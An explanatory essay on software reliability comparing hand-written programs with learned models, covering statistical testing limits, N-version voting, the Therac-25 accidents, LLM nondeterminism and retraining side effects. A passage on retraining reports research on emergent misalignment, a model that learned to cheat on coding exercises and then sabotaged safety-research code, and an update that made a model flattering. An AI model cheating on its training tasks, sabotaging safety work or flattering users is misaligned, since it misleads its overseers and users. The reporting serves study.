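In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can show that software fails as rarely as aircraft require. They considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about 10^10 hours between failures on average. Engineers testing 10,000 copies in parallel would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure, and a single failure gives a poor estimate of the rate.

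Programs usually fail less often as engineers remove faults, so Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating this trend to estimate the failure rate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

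The waiting time also depends on how often a component has to act. A flight computer handles about ten inputs a second, and testing one copy at that speed would take 1.14 million years to produce an expected failure. If the component had to act only once a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the wait would be 16 days. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests of a control program already in service. Showing with 99% confidence that such a program fails less than once in a million inputs takes 4.61 million tests. At Ashmore's speed of 320 tests a second per processor core, a 32-core computer would finish in under eight minutes.

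In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a conclusion similar to Butler and Finelli's. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, if engineers know nothing else about it. Both papers were about conventional software, so the impossibility of measuring very low failure rates does not set learned models apart.

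### Whether statistics can apply to a program

Symons and Horner argue that engineers cannot use ordinary statistics in this way. Statistical methods, they say, require errors to behave as a *random variable*, a quantity whose possible values have definite probabilities, and a program's branches break this requirement. In *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* (2016), they add that one part of a program might have definite error probabilities and another part might not. A sample could then happen to include only the first part.

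Daniels and Tudor (2022) report in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that many practising engineers are suspicious of using methods designed for random hardware failures to predict software failures.

These objections don't undermine the 3/n rule, because the randomness in its derivation comes from the choice of inputs, not from the program. The braking program with the mistyped 8 gives either a right or a wrong output for each possible input, and the probabilities of the failing inputs add up to p, as in Pai's definition of failure probability. The result of one random trial, 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, is therefore a random variable, however many branches the program has. If a program might never produce an output, engineers can count a late output as a failure.

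The confidence level already includes the risk, raised by Symons and Horner, that a sample misses part of a program's behaviour. If the failing inputs make up a thousandth of the profile, 3,000 random trials miss all of them about 5% of the time. The calculation does not depend on the number of paths. Symons and Horner argue that the sample would have to grow exponentially with that number, but they are testing whether errors follow a bell-shaped distribution, which the rule does not assume.

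Part of their argument still holds. They wanted to know how errors are distributed within a program, but the rule limits only the total failure rate. A path almost never taken under the profile could be wrong every time. If drivers meet a certain emergency once in ten million trips, a test of 3,000 random trips will almost certainly not include it, so a car that always fails in that emergency can pass. With both specified software and learned models, engineers can test such an emergency separately only if they have thought of it.

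### Conditions behind the estimate

The rule is valid only if the component does not change, the test inputs follow the operational profile and the testers recognise every failure.

Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free trials must start again if engineers change even one line of a program. In practice, they can often show from the code that a change to the display cannot affect the brakes. They usually cannot make such an argument after retraining a network, because training can change all the weights at once. The old test results are then weak evidence about the new version. Customers who use a model through an online service may not know when its developer has replaced it.

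A feed-forward network with fixed weights does have one advantage over many programs. The rule requires that nothing left over from one trial affects the next, and such a network keeps nothing between inputs. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, explains that an operating system breaks this condition because its behaviour depends on everything that has happened since it started. One trial is therefore a whole session from start to shutdown, and two sessions are very unlikely to be alike. A chatbot is more like the operating system. Each answer depends on the conversation so far, so engineers would have to count a whole conversation as one trial.

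The profile causes trouble for ordinary software too. Ladkin describes programs in which a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. The program then outputs data for its maintainers instead of doing its normal job. If a customer's planned use matches the program's past use except that this combination sometimes occurs, the program will fail regularly despite its perfect record. In another case, developers were sure that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it stopped working properly when assessors jammed the signals.

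Learned models are more vulnerable to a wrong profile, because developers usually take the training examples and the test set from the same collection. If the collection leaves out some condition, neither training nor testing covers it. In the rent example from the previous section, the formulas 20 × area and 400 × rooms fit the flats in the examples just as well as 10 × area + 200 × rooms does. Testing on more flats from the same collection cannot distinguish the three formulas, but for the open-plan flat the formulas give rents of 1,200, 400 and 800 euros.

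In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed that large networks have this problem, which they called *underspecification*. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test set, but their scores varied much more on pixelated pictures. The researchers found a similar spread in networks' scores on eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

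Newer models have the same problem. In 2025 Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft examined leading models with high scores on medical tests. The models often still answered correctly after the researchers removed the picture a question was about, and they changed their answers after trivial changes to the wording. Such a model can score as well as another on the test but do much worse with real patients.

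The students' missile-defence programs also looked alike after 200 tests, but in a million later tests the number of failures ranged from 0 to 9,656 per program. Both sets of tests came from the same distribution, so a larger sample was enough to separate the good programs from the bad. If the test distribution doesn't match actual use, a larger sample from it only makes engineers more confident in an inaccurate estimate of the failure rate.

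The rule also needs a reliable way to judge each output, which testers call a *test oracle*. Ashmore's team used an executable version of the formal specification as the oracle, and running it took up most of the testing time. If an oracle detects only half of the failures, the limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. When people label pictures, their mistakes limit how low an error rate the test can confirm. If one label in a hundred is wrong, engineers cannot use those labels to show that a network fails only once in a million pictures.

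Developers increasingly use one language model to judge the answers of another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself. If the judge and the other model make the same mistake, the judge marks it as correct.

The problems with the profile and the judge come mainly from the task, so the hand-written ARGO detector would have them too. The gap rule is a perfect judge for the learned cruise controller, although engineers would still have to find out how drivers brake in real traffic. The loss of old evidence after retraining, however, comes from learning itself.

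### Voting among several versions

Engineers could avoid impossibly long tests if they could combine several moderately reliable components. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. Suppose three versions each fail independently with probability p. The majority fails when at least two versions fail, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. If p is one in a million, this is about three in a trillion. But if all three versions fail on the same inputs, the vote is no more reliable than a single version.

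Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program without working together. For each of a million inputs, the researchers compared every program's 241 results with those of a trusted 28th program. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed.

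Some shared mistakes were easy to make. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested whether the angle between them was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson neither blamed the specification for the shared faults nor concluded that voting is useless. In another study, *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, researchers built 20 versions of a program and found that less than 12% of 61 faults were positively correlated between versions. Two of the shared faults were hard to detect, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. How often programs fail together therefore depends on the task and on how developers test the parts.

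In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI models as the programmers. They used 23 models in five coding tools to write versions in Pascal, Python and Rust from the original specification. They then ran the 48 of 69 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests on a million inputs. Changing the language hardly helped, because almost the same inputs caused failures in all three. Shape of Code's breakdown shows 424 to 426 shared failures within each language, out of 429 in total. Ron and colleagues traced many of the failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

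Voting still improved reliability. A single program failed 387 times in a million tests on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once.

Researchers have measured shared errors in learned models mostly with multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards to count how often pairs of language models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

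| Components | Shared failures | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 27 programs by students (Knight and Leveson) | 1,255 inputs in a million | about 127 |
| 48 programs by AI agents (Ron and colleagues) | 429 inputs in a million | about 115 |
| 71 language models, 14,042 questions (Kim and colleagues) | Same wrong answer in 60% of cases where both were wrong | 33% |
| 349 language models, 12,032 questions (Kim and colleagues) | Same wrong answer in 42% of cases where both were wrong | 13% |

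Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Engineers who pick the most accurate models for a vote may therefore pick models that fail together.

Later measurements show how little voting can gain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models on the same questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 1 means errors rise and fall together exactly. For human forecasters, it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

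The figures for programs and for language models measure different things, so they do not show which type shares more failures. Agreement on wrong answers also leaves out how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that includes both. It takes the cases where at least one model is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Some inputs are harder than others for both types of component, so engineers have to measure how often versions fail together instead of assuming independence. They cannot measure this when the rates are very low. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions are independent, two of them fail together about once in 10^10 hours. If the true figure were once in 10^7 hours, a 100-year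 test would probably show no shared failure.

### What regulators ask for instead

Because tests cannot establish such low rates, aviation authorities do not ask for a measured failure rate for critical software. DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, does not let engineers convert a program's criticality level into a failure rate. If the software's failure could cause a crash, they must instead meet 71 objectives, which include tracing code to requirements, having other people check much of the work, and showing that their tests meet the MC/DC coverage rule. Ladkin notes that IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for whole safety functions but no explicit ones for the software in them.

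Much of this evidence comes from people reading code and comparing it with requirements, which they cannot do with a network's weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second version of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. Under this guidance, developers have to define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that the training and test data represent them. They also have to keep the test data separate, document the training, assess how well the model will perform on new inputs, and check that small changes to an input do not cause large changes in the output. The guidance covers models whose weights stay fixed in use, and systems that assist people or work alongside them. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications on AI and opened them for comment. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes models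 that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service.

For cars, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to supplement ISO 26262. It requires developers to set safety requirements for the AI component, plan and check their data as carefully as other parts of the design, and document an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also keep collecting evidence after the car goes on sale.

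These documents mainly address the conditions behind the 3/n rule, since fixed weights keep the component unchanged and representative data approximate the operational profile. They do not give engineers a way to show that a learned model fails less than once in 10^9 hours. An engineer who needs that assurance can put an ordinary program between the model and the machine. If a cruise controller must never accelerate at more than 2 m/s², one line of code can cap its commands, and the engineer can verify that line without estimating how often the network would exceed the limit.

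## Reproducing, tracing and repairing a failure

A component that has passed its tests can still fail in use. Engineers then try to reproduce the failure, find its cause and change the component to prevent it from happening again. When they make the change, they predict that the failure will not return and that everything else will still work. Both predictions can be badly wrong even when people wrote every line of the software, as a series of accidents with a medical machine in the 1980s showed. Yet people often take these predictions for granted for a program and doubt that engineers can make them for a learned model.

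### The Therac-25 and a wrong diagnosis

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer. It treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing the beam at a metal target. For X-ray treatment, a turntable moved the target into the beam's path. For electron treatment, it moved in magnets that spread the electrons over a wider area. Producing X-rays required a much stronger beam, so a patient would receive a massive overdose if the machine fired at X-ray strength without the target in place.

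The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by AECL, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government records. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks that prevented unsafe treatments. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection. One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from the code of an older machine. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It still gave a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ that the computer would select the wrong mode, without justifying the number.

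The second accident happened in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. The machine stopped after five seconds and its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators normally did. After the fifth attempt, the machine shut down fully. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal single treatment.

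AECL could not reproduce the failure. Its engineers suspected that one of three switches had briefly given the wrong position for the turntable. They wired the suspected error into a machine and found weaknesses in the switches. They then redesigned the system so that it could still detect the turntable's position if any one switch failed, and AECL announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. The company also admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could only suspect the cause. Leveson and Turner think a software error was more likely.

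The wrong diagnosis made the next injury harder to recognise. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns after treatment. The hospital's staff did not suspect an overdose, because AECL had told them about the improvement. They considered her chemotherapy as a possible cause and X-rayed her heating pad. AECL told them in a letter that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had been no similar cases.

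### A fault that depended on typing speed

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, entered a man's prescription and noticed that she had typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to get back to the bottom of the screen. When she started the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She pressed the key to proceed, and the same thing happened. She could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later, and simulations done after the accident suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

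Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. The engineers suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

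The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They found that the message appeared only if someone edited the prescription quickly. Hager needed practice before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. The next day, an AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that speed mattered.

The fault was a race condition between tasks that shared stored values. Leveson and Turner describe how it worked:

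1. The program stored the treatment mode and energy in two bytes. One task used one byte to position the turntable, while another used the other byte to set the beam.
2. After reading its byte, the beam task spent about eight seconds setting magnets. During this time it repeatedly ran a delay routine, which was supposed to notice any edits.
3. The delay routine looked for edits only while a certain flag was on, and it turned the flag off at the end of its first run. The program therefore missed any edit during the rest of the eight seconds.
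4. If the operator changed "x" to "e" in that time, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The program appears to have had no check that the two agreed.

AECL repaired the fault by turning the flag off only after the program had set all the magnets. It also made the program check that the operator had finished editing. Until the repair was ready, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape the switch so that nobody could use the key.

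The older Therac-20 had the same fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that his machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. He found that certain unusual edits to a prescription caused this. Separate circuits in the machine had kept the beam off each time, so the fault did no more than blow fuses.

### A counter that returned to zero

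On 17 January 1987 a patient in Yakima was due to receive 86 rads in total. The operator had turned the turntable to a position with a light and a mirror for aligning the patient. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back, but the beam came on with it still in the alignment position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads, and died in April from complications of the overdose.

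AECL's engineers could not reproduce this failure either. After a week of checking the hardware, they examined the software and found a different fault from the one in Tyler. During set-up, one routine ran several hundred times and added one to a counter each time. Another routine checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th run. The operator had given the command at exactly such a moment, so the program skipped the check.

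If each run is equally likely to coincide with the command, this happens about once in 256 attempts. An investigator who repeats the procedure ten times has a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 765 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A programmer who notices the one-byte counter can predict the failure without running the machine. AECL repaired the fault by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero number instead of adding to it.

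Repairing the editing fault would not have removed this one. However, an AECL manager thought the whole set of changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the Yakima accident. The Yakima hospital had not yet received them. One of the changes was a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single abnormally strong pulse, whatever the program was doing. An FDA official thought the counter had probably caused the Hamilton accident too. If so, AECL's redesign of the switches had left the cause in place for 18 months.

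The FDA concluded that software alone could not ensure the machine's safety, and AECL's final plan contained more than 20 changes to hardware and software. Checking the repairs was also difficult. An FDA reviewer noted that AECL's test results appeared to show that the editing repair did not work, and AECL replied that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. Leveson and Turner conclude that AECL was wrong to assume that fixing one error would prevent future accidents, because "there is always another software bug".

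### Faults that vanish on a second run

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, suggested that most faults remaining in well-tested software behave like those in the Therac-25. He argued that testing removes the faults that cause a failure every time and leaves those that need an unusual coincidence. His examples included counter overflows and race conditions. If the program restarts and retries the operation, it usually succeeds because the conditions have changed slightly.

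Gray called such faults *Heisenbugs*, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg, because trying to observe them can make them disappear. He called the repeatable ones *Bohrbugs*, because they are as solid as the atom in Niels Bohr's model. To estimate how common each was, he examined the error logs of a spooler program on several dozen systems. When one copy of the program detected a fault, it stopped, and another copy retried the operation. The second copy also failed in only one of 132 cases. This was the only experiment Gray did on the question, and the logs left out wrong output that the program did not detect.

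Heisenbugs still cause systematic failures, but the conditions that trigger them include details that people rarely record, such as the time between two keystrokes. With a complete record of the keystrokes, their timing and the order in which the tasks ran, an engineer could have reproduced the Tyler accidents immediately. Hospitals later asked AECL for a printed record of the machine's actions to help them diagnose faults, but AECL answered that the computer did not have enough memory.

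### Why identical questions get different answers

Language models have a similar problem. Even when engineers turn off random sampling, so that a chatbot always picks the highest-scoring word, online services still give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It rounds 1,230 + 4 to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

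The researchers found that the order varied mainly because the set of requests sent to a server keeps changing. Many people had believed the cause was that thousands of small processors finish their work at unpredictable times, but a server that received exactly the same set of requests gave exactly the same results. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the additions. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The difference is usually tiny, but it can reverse the ranking of two words with almost equal scores. Each word then becomes part of the input for the next, so the rest of the answer may change too.

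Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with random sampling switched off. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Then 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 that he was born in "New York City".

When the researchers changed the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed the server; in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the best version of the new method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how other developers have since built on the method for a widely used serving program. Engineers who want to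 repeat an answer must also control the hardware, because the number and version of the processors can change a model's answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is especially strong in models that write out long reasoning, because an early difference can change the reasoning that follows.

The variation therefore comes from ordinary arithmetic in ordinary programs, and a weather simulation that added its numbers in a changing order would vary too. As with typing speed in Tyler, the number of other users affects the result, but the person who sees the failure does not know about it.

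### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Engineers can remove this variation, but most users receive a service that still has it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results of AI agents vary in practice. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent deals with customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of these 50 tasks because others had found errors in the rest.

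Each model ran every task five times. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of the runs of a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average over all tasks. A model that succeeds on all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. Four successes give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04.

The score can distinguish between models with the same accuracy. Suppose one model always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while another succeeds on four runs out of five on every task. Both are 80% accurate, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.36. Users of the first model can learn which tasks to avoid. With only five runs, the score is also slightly too high, because a model with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 instead of 0.

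Consistency was low for all 15 models, including the newest. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task and compared the models' accuracy on the rewordings and the originals. Many models did worse on the rewordings, though the latest did somewhat better than older ones. In another test, the researchers made tools fail with 20% probability, for example by returning an error. Most models handled these failures well, so rewording a task could reduce their accuracy more than tool failures.

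The researchers combined consistency, robustness to such changes, and the models' ability to predict their own success into one reliability score. Over 24 months of new releases, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. But the newest models' stated confidence matched their results better, and they broke the airline's rules less often.

The study does not show how much of the variation could be removed. The researchers switched off the random draw where they could, but the models that reason before answering do not allow this and ran with their normal settings. The results also come from only two sets of tasks, each with one way of connecting the models to tools.

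### Ordinary faults that look like a worse model

A learned model needs ordinary software to run, and a fault in that software can look like a decline in the model itself. In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic found three separate faults in the systems that serve the models, according to InfoQ (2025):

| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
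| The system sent some requests to the wrong servers | In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Engineers had set up some servers incorrectly | It corrupted some answers from three models between 25 August and 2 September |
| A hidden fault in a compiler | It affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks |

The misconfigured servers sometimes gave a high score to a word that did not belong, so an English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters. The compiler fault could make a server miss the most likely next word. Anthropic's engineers reported that this fault appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were on, which makes it a Heisenbug in Gray's sense.

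The faults overlapped, and each produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). The first fault appeared on 5 August. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on 17 September (*Model output quality*, 2025).

These were faults in specified software, and engineers could remove each one without retraining the models. They were hard to find partly because a language model has no specification that makes a single bad answer stand out. If a payroll system sent 16% of its requests to the wrong server and got the wages wrong, staff would quickly notice. A chatbot makes mistakes even when its servers work, so a rise in mistakes can look like chance.

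A similar episode followed in 2026, when users found that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in the product and reported that, at first, neither its employees' own use of the tool nor its standard tests had reproduced it. One change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 in the final answer. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from this instruction. During the investigation, Anthropic ran broader tests that removed parts of the instructions and found that this one had lowered quality by 3%. It withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

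That instruction resembled a code change in that it had a definite place and a stated reason, and engineers could remove it. But they could not tell by reading it that limiting the length of answers would make the model write worse code.

### Repairs that cause new faults

Repairs to ordinary software can also do harm. In 2011 Zuoning Yin and colleagues examined repairs made after release to four large operating systems, including Linux, and found that 14.8% to 24.4% of the repairs they sampled were themselves wrong. Of the wrong repairs, 43% led to crashes, freezes, lost data or security problems. Repairs to faults that depend on timing, like the one in Tyler, were wrong most often, at 39%.

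Gray described a dilemma for people who run computers over when to install software repairs. A study at Tandem had found that many breakdowns came from known faults that already had repairs, which is a reason to install every repair immediately. But changes also caused many breakdowns, and maintenance alone accounted for a quarter of those Gray analysed. The study therefore advised customers to install a software repair only if the fault was already causing trouble.

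Faults in software that uses machine learning appear to take even more work to repair. Morovati and colleagues studied 386 problem reports from 40 such systems and examined 109 faults in the machine-learning components. Repairing these took more separate changes, in more files and more lines, than repairing faults elsewhere in the same systems. However, the study covered faults in the code that builds and trains models, not faults in the weights, which can't be repaired by changing a line of code.

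### What retraining changes

Engineers usually repair a learned model by training it further on examples of the right behaviour. The single unit from the first section shows why this has side effects. The training step that raised its output from 1 to about 1.12 for a speed of 12 metres per second and a distance of 10 metres also raised its output from 6 to about 6.28 for 30 metres per second and 20 metres. This unintended change was more than twice as large as the intended one.

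By contrast, correcting the mistyped 8 in the braking program changes its output only on the inputs where it failed, and an engineer can prove this without running a test.

Training a large model on one task can change its behaviour on tasks that seem unrelated. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a programming request with insecure code and does not tell the user. The model then often wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did.

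Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on insecure code became harmful in other ways, which they called *emergent misalignment*. When they trained a model on the same code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security class, the model did not become harmful in other ways. The wider harm seems to have come from the apparent purpose of the examples rather than from the code itself.

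Other researchers soon found the effect with different examples. In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, even in a model with only half a billion weights. That month, researchers at OpenAI found patterns inside a model that corresponded to a "toxic persona" and predicted the harmful answers. The researchers restored normal behaviour by training on a few hundred harmless examples. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that the effect could arise without any deliberately harmful examples. A model that learned to cheat on programming exercises during training also became more likely to sabotage code for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises largely prevented the wider change.

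Most of these researchers were trying to cause harm to study it, so their results do not show how often a well-meant repair goes wrong. But repairs use the same procedure on the same weights, and side effects do occur in products. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed through its tests, then withdrew it within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. Restoring the old weights brought back the old behaviour exactly, as restoring an old version of a program would.

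### Naming a cause and removing it alone

If engineers record everything and fix the order of the arithmetic, they can replay any failure of a program or a model. For the Therac-25, they could then find the step that turned a flag off too early, predict which other treatments would go wrong, and repair the program by moving that step.

Replaying a neural network's failure shows every multiplication that led to the wrong output. Nearly all the weights contribute, so no single weight is the cause the way the misplaced step was. Engineers can sometimes identify a cause outside the network, such as too few night pictures in the training data, but adding more and retraining may also change the outputs for daytime pictures. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat retraining as a form of repair and warn that test evidence expires when the model changes. They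 advise engineers to retest the affected parts after every change. For a retrained model, that may mean retesting everything it does.

Researchers have tried to make repairs more precise. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed single facts in a language model by adjusting the weights of one layer, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Later studies found that such edits often fail to change facts that depend on the edited one, and that making many in a row damages the model's other abilities. In 2021 Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur showed how to calculate the smallest change to one layer that makes a network correct on a chosen set of inputs. Their method guarantees correct outputs for those inputs but not for others.

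Hand-written programs can also be hard to repair without causing new failures, even when the cause is known. When the ARGO car's pedestrian detector missed a person, its programmers could trace the miss to its uniformity check. Relaxing the check would let the program find that person, but the program might also start to report walls and posts as people, because no rule separates all pedestrians from everything else.

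When a learned model has a specification, engineers can check a repair even if they can't trace the failure. If a verification tool finds an input for which the cruise controller lets the gap become too short, they may be unable to say which weights caused it. They can still retrain the controller and run the tool again on every allowed input. If the proof succeeds, they know that the repair has not broken the gap rule anywhere else. AECL had no such assurance about its repairs to the Therac-25.

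## Foreseeing failures as an operator

Most people who depend on a component, such as airline pilots or chatbot users, never see its code, weights or test results, and have to judge from its behavior alone when it will go wrong. Kandul et al. (2023) define predictability as a person's ability to foresee an AI system's output. They separate it from understanding how the system works, because someone can also predict a system's performance from its past accuracy. Research on control rooms and cockpits suggests that operators often could not foresee the failures of ordinary automation, although the common view implies that they could until learned models arrived.

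### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examines what people still have to do once a computer controls an industrial plant or an aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mainly has to watch the computer and take over when something goes wrong.

Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed both to watch an automated system for failures and to check its decisions. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because engineers install computers to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person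 can.

Taking over from automatic control is hard because skills fade without use, and an operator needs more skill than usual when a plant is behaving abnormally. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. If a tank leaks, for example, the controller opens the inlet valve further and the level stays normal until the valve is fully open.

Training is also limited, because trainers can prepare operators only for failures that somebody has thought of. Bainbridge wrote that "no one can be taught about unknown properties of the system" and recommended teaching general strategies for dealing with them. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concluded that technology had since become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

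### Automation that surprised pilots

A flight-management system can steer an airliner along a programmed route and control its altitude and speed. The pilot enters targets and chooses a *mode*, a setting that determines what the system controls and how. The Boeing 737-300 had at least five ways to change altitude. The system also changed mode by itself, for instance when the plane reached a target altitude.

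Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew this aircraft for one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply.

The researchers then built a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the problems pilots had described. Twenty pilots flew it, of whom 14 had flown the aircraft in regular service and 6 had almost finished training on it. During the flight, the researchers asked the pilots what the system would do next and how they would handle certain events.

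| Task | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Routine jobs, such as changing the route | On each job, fewer than 6 had difficulty |
| Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | 16 left out a necessary step |
| Predicting the mode displays during the take-off run | 5 named the two main ones, and 1 predicted the whole sequence |
| Leaving the automatic approach mode after it has locked on to the runway's guidance signals | 3 knew all three ways to do it, and 7 knew none |

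Sixteen pilots failed to disconnect the autothrottle, which controls engine power. Below 64 knots, it pushes the throttles forward to take-off power. If a pilot pulls the throttles back at 40 knots without disconnecting the autothrottle, they will move forward again. Some pilots could describe how the autothrottle worked but did not apply this knowledge to the abandoned take-off.

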